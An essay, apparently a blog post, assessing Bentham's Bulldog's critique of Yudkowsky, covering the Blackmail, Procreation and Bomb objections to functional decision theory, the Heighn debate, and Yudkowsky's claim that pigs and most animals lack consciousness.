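Bentham's Bulldog summarises FDT, slightly inaccurately, as choosing the act whose algorithm yields more "than any other cognitive algorithm". FDT agents ask what would happen if their own procedure reached a different conclusion, and explicitly not what would happen if they had a different procedure. The difference matters later, when he invents demons that pay people for following one theory or another.

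### Blackmail, Procreation and Bomb

The first two counterexamples come from *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In the post's version of Blackmail, a man threatens to publish your most embarrassing secrets unless you pay him a dollar. The chance that he would blackmail someone who would refuse is one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰). FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse almost never get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when you are already being blackmailed.

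In Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, though you would still rather live miserably than never have existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably not have had you. So FDT recommends having children and being miserable, even though your choice can't affect your birth.

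The third comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate is one in 10²⁴. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the only person in the universe, and you will never face a predictor again.

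Under FDT, you should take Left, because FDT evaluates the choice as a policy adopted before anybody knows what the note will say. Someone who will take Left even after reading such a note almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing, but burns to death in one case in 10²⁴. Someone who will take Right in response to the note pays $100 when she gets it. The first policy is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing more than $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶, which is far more money than exists. But you have already read the note, so you know that taking Left will kill you and that you can survive by paying $100.

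MacAskill uses Bomb to test FDT against a principle he introduced earlier, Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you know for certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. FDT violates this principle in Bomb, while under both CDT and EDT you should take Right. The argument doesn't depend on any view of Newcomb's problem, so even a committed one-boxer can reject FDT because of Bomb.

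Some LessWrong commenters replied that the note is far more likely to be false than the predictor is to have made a mistake that happens once in 10²⁴ predictions. That would be reasonable in real life, but MacAskill stipulates that the note is true, so the question is what FDT recommends in that case.

### The demon who creates people without legs

Scott Alexander, the blogger whose judgement the post recommends trusting, was among those who defended FDT on the EA Forum, though he said he was about ten years behind on the subject. He and Bentham's Bulldog argued over a demon that creates only people it predicts will cut off their legs once they exist. These people would rather live without legs than not live at all, but they would most like to live and keep their legs. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that anyone who finds himself alive should obviously keep his legs.

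Alexander said that he would cut off his legs. He argued that he could decide now to be someone who keeps such bargains, and that a demon able to foresee what people would write on the EA Forum would then create him and not Bentham's Bulldog. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that binding yourself in advance is beneficial if you can do it, and that anyone building an AI that will often meet Newcomb's problem should program it to take one box. But he denied that either point makes the later act rational. Alexander called this the strongest objection to FDT and granted that keeping the bargain would be "irrational" in some sense. He also admitted that he wouldn't literally stop existing if he kept his legs.

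Alexander found a contradiction in the story, because it combines a demon that is always right with a person who is free to prove it wrong. Bentham's Bulldog removed the contradiction by letting the demon err once in a million times. Alexander answered that the one person who keeps his legs has won a lottery, and winning a lottery isn't a strategy anyone can rely on. He was right about that, but he also said that this person could notice the demon's mistake and avoid cutting off his legs, which is all Bentham's Bulldog argued he should do.

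Bentham's Bulldog made concessions too. He called FDT the weakest example in his post, was about 95% confident that it is wrong, and gave one-boxing about a 35% chance of being right. He was 80% confident that FDT's recommendation to cut off your legs is crazy, meaning that almost anyone who thought about it for years without bias would give it up. With those doubts, he still has a reasonable case against FDT, but he shouldn't call it bankrupt.

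### The debate with Heighn

Bentham's Bulldog then looked for someone to debate on LessWrong, and a user called Heighn accepted. They exchanged four posts in September 2023. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (omnizoid is Bentham's Bulldog's name on the forums), Heighn defended FDT in all three cases, using the odds before the prediction to answer Blackmail and Bomb. If exposure of your secrets would cost you the equivalent of $1,000,000, a policy of refusing the blackmailer costs 10⁻⁹⁴ dollars on average, while a policy of paying costs about one dollar. Heighn specified that this assumes a blackmailer who predicts his victims' choices. If he instead threatens everybody, and only one person in a googol refuses, FDT recommends paying. Bentham's Bulldog later accepted this reading, so the two agreed on what the case was and on what FDT recommends.

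Heighn argued that in Bomb you make the decision twice, once in the predictor's simulation and once at the boxes, and that Guaranteed Payoffs should apply to the first decision. But MacAskill's principle is about someone who already knows where the bomb is, so Heighn has replaced it with a different principle, without explaining why this person should ignore what she knows.

Heighn had a better point about Procreation, which they called unfair to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem fair if it rewards people for what they will predictably do, but not if it rewards them for the procedure they use to decide. Schwarz had compared an FDT child with a CDT child, who has the happier life. But because the father follows FDT, his choice is tied to an FDT child's and not to a CDT child's. The two children therefore face different problems, so the comparison proves little.

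Heighn offered two variants. In the first, the father follows CDT, and Heighn said that CDT agents would then never exist while FDT agents would live happily. But a father who follows CDT stays childless whatever theory his child would have followed, so FDT agents wouldn't exist either. In the fairer variant, Procreation*, the father followed the same theory as the child, so FDT agents live miserably and CDT agents are never born. Bentham's Bulldog missed the mistake in the first variant and never discussed the second. He could have repeated his point about the demon, that anyone making the decision already exists.

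His reply, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, argued that all of Heighn's answers confuse what type of agent to be with what to do once you are in a situation. He thought FDT was a fine account of the first, at least in many circumstances, but a terrible account of the second. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn denied that the two differ. He argued that nobody can perform an act without a decision procedure that produces it, and that anyone with that procedure is the type of agent who performs the act, so the act is wise if and only if being that type of agent is wise.

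This argument shows that the act and the disposition always come together, but not that they have the same value, because a predictor can respond to the disposition before you act. A disposition to refuse the blackmailer keeps him away, but if he comes anyway, refusing him only gets your secrets published.

Bentham's Bulldog pointed this out in his closing post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, which lists four disagreements. The first is whether the rational act can differ from the act of the agent you would want to be. Here he repeated an example from his first reply, a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and added others, such as roving bands who beat up followers of FDT. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had dealt with such cases years earlier. The demon and the bands treat people according to the theory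 they hold, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes they take. Bentham's Bulldog only repeated that his examples show that you sometimes lose by being rational.

The second disagreement, over Procreation, made no progress. Bentham's Bulldog had said that FDT agents could do better by following CDT, and Heighn had replied that the choice was whether to have children, not which theory to follow. Bentham's Bulldog now wrote that people who take his advice "objectively do better", though he had just spent a section arguing that how well people do is no measure of how rational they are.

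The third is whether FDT deserves to be called crazy, which depends largely on what experts think of it. The fourth concerns MacAskill's argument about sharp boundaries. Suppose some physical process, like the lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also determines whether the money is there. FDT tells you to take both boxes. Now suppose a person looks at the process and places the money accordingly. MacAskill expects an FDT supporter to want to switch to one box, and that switch seems arbitrary.

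Heighn replied that the person's presence doesn't matter, because the person in MacAskill's example looks only at the lesion-like process and not at your reasoning. There is still no subjunctive dependence, so FDT still tells you to take both. Bentham's Bulldog insisted that the person examines your brain to see what it will decide. As a commenter told him, that changes MacAskill's example, and Heighn is right about the original.

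But MacAskill had a second version, which Heighn did not address, in which the process gets slightly more complicated at each step until it becomes a full predictor that models your reasoning. At some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Subjunctive dependence doesn't help here unless somebody can say how closely a process must resemble your reasoning to count. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), a defence of FDT, Soares and Levinstein admit that a full version needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and an account of what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output. They leave both to future work. This gap is a more serious problem for FDT than Procreation is, because without these accounts nobody can say in general what the theory recommends.

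### Judging acts or judging procedures

One LessWrong commenter asked Bentham's Bulldog to explain the dispute to a foreigner who had never heard the word "rational". It is hard to find a factual disagreement between the two sides. Both agree that FDT agents make more money in Newcomb's problem, that CDT agents do better once they are blackmailed, and that FDT agents are blackmailed less often.

CDT and FDT differ on what a decision theory should evaluate. CDT ranks the acts open to you now, given how things stand. FDT ranks the possible outputs of your decision procedure, including their effects through other people's predictions, and recommends acting on the best one. In Bomb, FDT recommends Left because it is the best output, even though Right is the best act.

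Judging procedures looks more attractive in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her on arrival. Once in town, you have no further use for her, so under CDT you should keep the money. She foresees this and drives off without you. A commenter suggested this case to Bentham's Bulldog because it has the same structure as Procreation without the unfairness. He replied that in this case you can try to be rational at an earlier moment. That helps you only if you can bind yourself then, because under CDT you have no reason to keep your word afterwards.

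CDT's followers can foresee this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor makes her prediction, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. Wei Dai, whose "updateless" decision theory was a forerunner of FDT, wrote under one of the debate posts that "just use CDT" is therefore unsatisfactory, since anyone who followed it and could rewrite their own mind would want to stop following it. Bentham's Bulldog can accept all of this, because he thinks it is sometimes rational to make yourself act irrationally later, even though the later act is still irrational.

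If the predictor works by running a simulation, you might be the simulation, and your choice would then cause her to fill a box or leave out a bomb. A CDT agent who took this seriously might act as FDT recommends, which would avoid the conflict. Max H. raised a similar possibility on the EA Forum, and Bentham's Bulldog answered by stipulating decisive evidence that you aren't in a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) develops the idea formally. It treats predictors and copies as "dependants", whose behaviour is a function of the agent's own policy, and examines whether different beliefs about which of them you are can lead CDT to the policy that was best in advance. Even if this works, it doesn't help with Bomb as MacAskill tells it, where you know you are the one standing at the boxes.

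FDT's defenders could avoid the absurdity by saying that their theory only ranks procedures, for instance for AI designers. Bentham's Bulldog would then have little to object to. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as "the normative principle for action", so they have to tell the person holding the note to take Left. That is hard to accept, and it is reasonable to reject the theory because of it. CDT also has an implication that is hard to accept, since its defenders must call people rational who predictably leave with $1,000 when they could have left with a million. Bentham's Bulldog treats FDT's implication as proof of a basic error, although he was himself only about 65% sure that CDT's was worth accepting.

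### What academics think of it

Bentham's Bulldog supports the word "crazy" by appealing to experts. He wrote that he didn't know of a single academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, and that those he mentions it to respond with "derision and laughter". When a commenter asked for names, he listed Schwarz, MacAskill and a friend studying for a doctorate. He also said in the comments that he wasn't sure whether any published philosophy paper defends FDT.

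The academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defends functional decision theory (FDT) in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the field. David Mathers, a commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, told Bentham's Bulldog about the paper on the EA Forum and said that it took FDT "well out of the crank zone".

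The paper's main target is CDT. In the puzzle it is named after, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted, with certainty, whether you will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in that city. You value your life at $1,000. If you follow CDT, fleeing looks better when you expect to stay, and staying looks better when you expect to flee. On one leading version of CDT, you stop deliberating when you are 50.05% confident that you will stay, because the two options are then equally good. Soares and Levinstein assume that you then toss a mental coin with those odds. You die in either city, and nearly half the time you have also wasted a dollar. An FDT agent sees that Death will be in whichever city she decides on, so she stays and keeps the dollar.

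Schwarz's verdict was also milder than the post suggests. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and, according to Mathers, recommended that they revise and resubmit it. Mathers thought this remarkable for authors without formal training in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the other referee had rejected it. Schwarz plainly didn't believe the theory, but referees don't usually invite another draft of a paper they consider worthless.

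MacAskill supports Bentham's Bulldog's general picture, writing that many people in the rationalist community take FDT very seriously and that academic decision theorists don't. He also says that academics have hardly discussed it in public, and he offers his critique as "a sign of respect". So most specialists seem to have passed over the theory, and few have published a refutation. Alexander pointed to several able researchers who found FDT compelling after long study, but another commenter noted that they came from circles already sympathetic to Yudkowsky's outlook, and the academic specialists aren't neutral either.

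FDT has little support from outside philosophy. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated a competition between agents following different decision theories, and the FDT agents performed well. Such a simulation measures which type of agent prospers, and FDT's critics often agree with its defenders on that question.

Specialists haven't settled the older dispute between EDT and CDT either. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still names them as the two particularly influential schools and finds no consensus between them. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses FDT, and defends CDT by moving in four steps from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. Anyone who thinks CDT gets Newcomb's problem wrong has to say at which step it starts to go wrong. The paper concludes that FDT, too, should recommend smoking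 at the second step, where the lesion affects people's decision rule as well as their desire to smoke. It also argues that in its realistic version of Newcomb's problem, the taunt that two-boxers are never rich counts against FDT as much as against CDT. If so, FDT loses its best-known advantage when the predictor works in an ordinary physical way. The paper still calls FDT "an interesting alternative to both CDT and EDT", whereas Bentham's Bulldog had compared calling FDT crazy to what people say about creationism and a flat Earth.

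## Are pigs and other animals conscious?

In a 2014 Facebook discussion, which a blog reprinted in December 2015, Yudkowsky argued that pigs and nearly all other animals are almost certainly not conscious. Bentham's Bulldog makes this his third charge and says it may be the most extreme example of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Yudkowsky's 2023 reply to the post stopped before it reached this charge, so his side of the argument has to come from the Facebook discussion and his remarks elsewhere.

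### Someone to feel the pain

Yudkowsky accepts that a pig's brain does much of what a human brain does in response to injury. But he thinks a mind has experiences only if it has a reflective self-model, one that represents its own mental states. When a person is injured, the self-model registers the pain signal, so there is someone to feel the pain. A pig has a similar signal but lacks "the reflective self-awareness that creates someone to listen to it". He therefore thinks that a pig that squeals and struggles feels nothing, not even a simpler version of human pain.

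The signals can be very simple. In *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, Jemist (2021) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that even adjusting a neural network's weights would feel like something if it happened to a mind with a self-model.

Some LessWrong commenters thought Yudkowsky was using "conscious" to mean "self-aware", which would make the dispute partly about words. Rival Voices argues otherwise in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why*, using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all, while access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, report and self-awareness. Most people assume that a baby or a chicken could have experiences with little access consciousness. Yudkowsky denies this, so he and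 Bentham's Bulldog disagree about whether pigs feel anything.

### The evidence from other mammals

Bentham's Bulldog relies mainly on two papers. In one, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp compares what people report feeling, what their brains are doing, and how the feeling changes their behaviour. When he finds the same brain structures and behaviour in other mammals, he infers that they have the feeling too. The structures behind the basic emotions are much older than human beings, and stimulating them electrically produces emotions in people. Other mammals also get addicted to opioids, and studies of what animals crave are a good guide to which drugs will be addictive in humans.

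In the other paper, Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David Edelman list features that distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people. When people are awake, fast, irregular, low-amplitude electrical activity is widespread in their brains. This activity depends on the thalamus and cortex working together, and deep coma and general anaesthesia disrupt it. Other mammals have it too, and the brain system that supports it first appeared more than 100 million years ago.

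Neither paper refutes Yudkowsky by itself, because he expected findings of this kind. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures, had told Yudkowsky that nearly all experts disagreed with him. Yudkowsky answered that he would be impressed if they had worked out how an "inner listener" functions, found it in the human brain, and shown that animals have one. He expected to learn only that some brain area "lights up when humans are sad" and that pigs have it too.

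This objection is reasonable because the people whose reports Panksepp relies on have both the emotional structures and a self-model. If a patient reports fear when a surgeon stimulates one of those structures, activity there may be enough to produce fear, or the patient may feel it only because a self-model registers the activity. We can't tell which explanation is right by finding the same structure in a pig. Seth, Baars and Edelman describe their features as *necessary* for consciousness in humans, but a pig could have all of them and still lack something else that is necessary.

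Bentham's Bulldog replies that we shouldn't suppose, without evidence, that some magic in the human brain makes the same structures produce feelings only in us. Self-modelling isn't magic, and people plainly do more of it than pigs, but Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that it makes the difference between feeling and not feeling. He gives none in the parts of the discussion that Bentham's Bulldog quotes. He said instead that nobody had shown him a better theory on which pigs are conscious. Rob Wiblin, an effective altruist in the discussion, asked why he assumed by default that animals lack experience. Pigs share our ancestry, much of our anatomy and much of our behaviour when hurt, so it makes more sense to start by assuming that they do have experience.

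Bentham's Bulldog also says that Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't read the experts' arguments. Yudkowsky didn't quite admit that, but he guessed at what the research contained, which he would hardly have done if he had read it. His guess fits part of Panksepp's method but leaves out the behaviour, drugs and electrical stimulation. He had a good objection to one kind of evidence, but he dismissed a whole field without checking how much of it the objection covered.

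### Panic, flow and early childhood

Pearce's argument is better because it tests the theory on human beings. People largely stop reflecting on themselves during blind panic, orgasm and nightmares, yet these are some of their most intense experiences. If experience depends on reflection, someone fleeing a fire should feel less when panic takes over.

Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said he wasn't sure that people in an unreflective state of flow are conscious. He gave "serious consideration" to the idea that he himself is conscious only while wondering whether he is, though he thought it more likely false than true. He would not be very surprised to learn that children typically develop an inner listener at the age of six. He would be "fairies-in-the-garden shocked" if newborn babies turned out to be sentient, but he would still be very averse to hurting one, because the pain might harm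 the conscious person it later becomes.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that he has memories from before he was six. Jemist suggests an answer on Yudkowsky's behalf: a child might store memories without being conscious and experience them only when recalling them later. Rival Voices compares this to a refrigerator light that comes on only when you open the door, so that you wrongly think it was on all along. Jemist's answer could explain the memories, but it makes the theory very hard to test. People have to reflect on an experience to report it, so no report could show that they had the experience without reflection.

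A weaker version of the theory handles panic better. A self-model might always run in the background, so someone fleeing a fire still represents himself as frightened without stopping to think about it. But if the theory requires less reflection, more animals are likely to count as conscious.

A commenter on the EA Forum argued in 2023 that theories of this general kind can include mammals and birds, as can the illusionists' view of experience. The commenter cited studies of animal self-recognition, and a comment under Jemist's post lists many such studies. In one, pigs learned to press levers in one pattern when a drug made them anxious and another when they were calm, then applied the rule to anxiety in general. The pigs may have been responding to a racing heart, as the commenter admits, but they were at least tracking their own condition. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that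 any animal that can direct its attention needs a model of it, and he guesses that most mammals and birds have one.

The mirror studies are less helpful. In one experiment, pigs seemed to use a mirror to find things they couldn't see directly. But when researchers repeated the experiment, only one of eleven piglets with experience of mirrors took the detour that the mirror revealed. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, has passed the full mirror test by trying to remove a mark it could see only in its reflection, though critics point out that it cleans similar-looking parasites off other fish. Using mirror studies to decide which animals are conscious might therefore mean counting the wrasse but not the pig. In any case, Yudkowsky's theory requires an animal to represent its own mental states, which is different from recognising its own body.

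### Philosophers who have held similar views

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that there is "quite literally, no good reason to believe" Yudkowsky's view. On the EA Forum, David Mathers agreed that few specialists hold anything like it, but pointed out that some serious ones have. Peter Carruthers used to deny that animals are conscious, arguing that they can't have thoughts about their own thoughts. He later changed his mind, for reasons Mathers didn't find convincing. Daniel Dennett also seemed to deny it in a 1995 paper, although Mathers found the paper ambiguous on rereading it. Another commenter noted that in a later panel discussion Dennett said without reservation that chickens and octopuses are conscious.

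Carruthers's old position was a higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. Rival Voices classes Yudkowsky's view as a higher-order theory too. Bentham's Bulldog had listed higher-order theories among those that probably imply that animals are conscious. Mathers thought this far from obvious, since philosophers often object to these theories because they seem to imply that animals are not conscious. When told about Dennett, Bentham's Bulldog replied that he had never deferred much to Dennett.

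Bentham's Bulldog is less confident than his language suggests. He gives a 92% probability that almost all mammals are conscious, which leaves an 8% chance that a good many are not. His figures are 80% for almost all reptiles, 60% for fish and 30% for insects. Jemist, who wanted somebody to explain why chickens are so unlikely to be conscious, gave Yudkowsky's theory about 15%. Neither treats the theory as impossible, but both object to Yudkowsky being nearly sure of it.

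### Why Yudkowsky is so confident

One of Yudkowsky's defenders on LessWrong, who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about animals, called the claim a "random thing" that Yudkowsky had said on Facebook and Twitter and never argued for. The defender saw nothing wrong with holding a belief without explaining it to strangers. That is fair, but readers who haven't seen Yudkowsky's reasons have only his word to go on, and Bentham's Bulldog's main point is that they shouldn't rely on it.

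In comments under Jemist's post, Nate Soares tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasons. As he understands it, Yudkowsky starts by asking what causes people to talk about consciousness. He lists everything they say about it, from philosophers' thought experiments to children wondering whether others see the same green, and tries to work out an algorithm that would say all these things for the same reasons people do. Soares compares him to someone who has looked inside a watch and understood how the gears turn the hands. That person can be confident even if others still think spirits move the hands. In Soares's account, Yudkowsky has found much of the algorithm and can see that a mind running it would have other abilities that chickens lack.

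This would explain his confidence, but nobody else can check it, because he hasn't published the algorithm. One commenter found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky had a working theory of consciousness, importantly different from existing ones, and didn't think it worth writing up. Another recalled him saying that he was withholding details in case trolls used them to build something that suffers as much as possible. Even with the details, the argument would have a gap. An algorithm that explains why people *talk* about experience might include a lot that is needed for talking but not for experience, and Soares himself says that a creature can be conscious without claiming to be.

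### A quotation used twice

In the Facebook discussion, Yudkowsky also described the view that pigs aren't conscious as "not all that inaccessible to a reasonable third party", then listed people who would not be able to follow it, including anyone "who maintains some doubt about physicalism". *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* quotes the passage twice. Bentham's Bulldog correctly introduces it as a remark about that view in the section on animals, but in the section on zombies he presents it as contempt for people who can't grasp Yudkowsky's "demonstrably fallacious reply to zombies".

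Yudkowsky was answering people who asked why he was so confident about animals. He mentioned belief in zombies, and then doubts about physicalism, to explain whose disagreement he felt free to ignore. The passage shows that he looks down on such people, so Bentham's Bulldog's complaint about arrogance still holds. But Bentham's Bulldog uses this one remark as evidence of two offences, without telling readers of the zombie section that Yudkowsky was talking about pigs.

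The passage also weakens the defence that Yudkowsky never expected to convince anybody. He thought a reasonable outsider could see that he was right, even though he hadn't given outsiders the argument.

### Expert opinion and Yudkowsky's later remarks

Expert opinion was already against Yudkowsky in 2014 and has moved further against him since. In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They found strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They called it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect an animal. In a background note quoted in *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness*, they added that it would be wrong to speak of "proof" or "certainty", because the nature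 of consciousness is still in dispute.

In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) takes the declaration as a sign that scientists are coming to accept what most people already believed about their pets. The declaration gives its signatories' view of the evidence. It doesn't test Yudkowsky's theory, and there is still no agreed theory of consciousness to test it against. Eric Schwitzgebel begins *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, by arguing that experts don't know which AI systems will be conscious and that "all is fog". That uncertainty makes it harder to be sure that pigs are conscious or nearly sure that they aren't.

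Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. He argued that newborns aren't conscious at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in 2023, and late in 2025 he caused a stir on Twitter by writing that chickens have no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Bentham's Bulldog responded with *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense*. He wrote that he doesn't consider Yudkowsky a crank and that nobody should dismiss the risks of AI because of Yudkowsky's views on chickens. He also argued that even someone who is fairly sure of Yudkowsky's theory shouldn't be sure enough to neglect animal welfare.

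The scale of factory farming strengthens the case against Yudkowsky's confidence. A LessWrong commenter estimated that animals spend about 100 billion years of life in factory farms every year. If there is only a 1% chance that they can suffer, the expected amount of life spent in bad conditions by animals that can suffer is still a billion years every year. Yudkowsky would have to be far more than 99% sure that they can't suffer before he could safely ignore their treatment.

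### The effect on animal welfare

Bentham's Bulldog considers the view harmful as well as wrong. He says he has heard "lots of people" say that Yudkowsky's views on animal consciousness are why they aren't vegan. An EA Forum commenter went further and said that Yudkowsky had made rationalists less open to caring about animals. The commenter's main evidence was that LessWrong users had received a post by Bentham's Bulldog on fish farming much less warmly than EA Forum users had. The commenter was 85% confident that rationalists care less about animals than committed effective altruists do, and 75% confident that Yudkowsky had significantly influenced rationalists' views. For the second claim, the commenter cited only having often heard rationalists repeat Yudkowsky's opinions.

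Max H. doubted that a few Facebook posts could have had a "huge influence". Another commenter pointed out that indifference to farm animals is common among people who have never read Yudkowsky. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 48% said it was permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances and 45% said it wasn't.

People close to Yudkowsky have also reached their own conclusions. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run Yudkowsky's institute, later investigated which creatures deserve moral concern, working for a large charitable funder. His *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* begins with the funder's aim of extending empathy to every being that warrants it, "including animals". Rob Bensinger, another colleague, said that he didn't share Yudkowsky's views. In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* he quotes a proposal that humans evolved to feel far more pain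 than other animals because they could ask one another for help, which would mean that animals suffer less than humans but still feel something.

Arguments like Yudkowsky's can still change people's minds. Under a LessWrong post defending a similar view, one reader called the post the most persuasive thing they had read against their veganism. But nobody in the exchange offered a survey of rationalists' diets or the reasons for them. The claim that Yudkowsky turned the community away from animal welfare therefore rests on anecdotes and a comparison of two forums that differ in many other ways.
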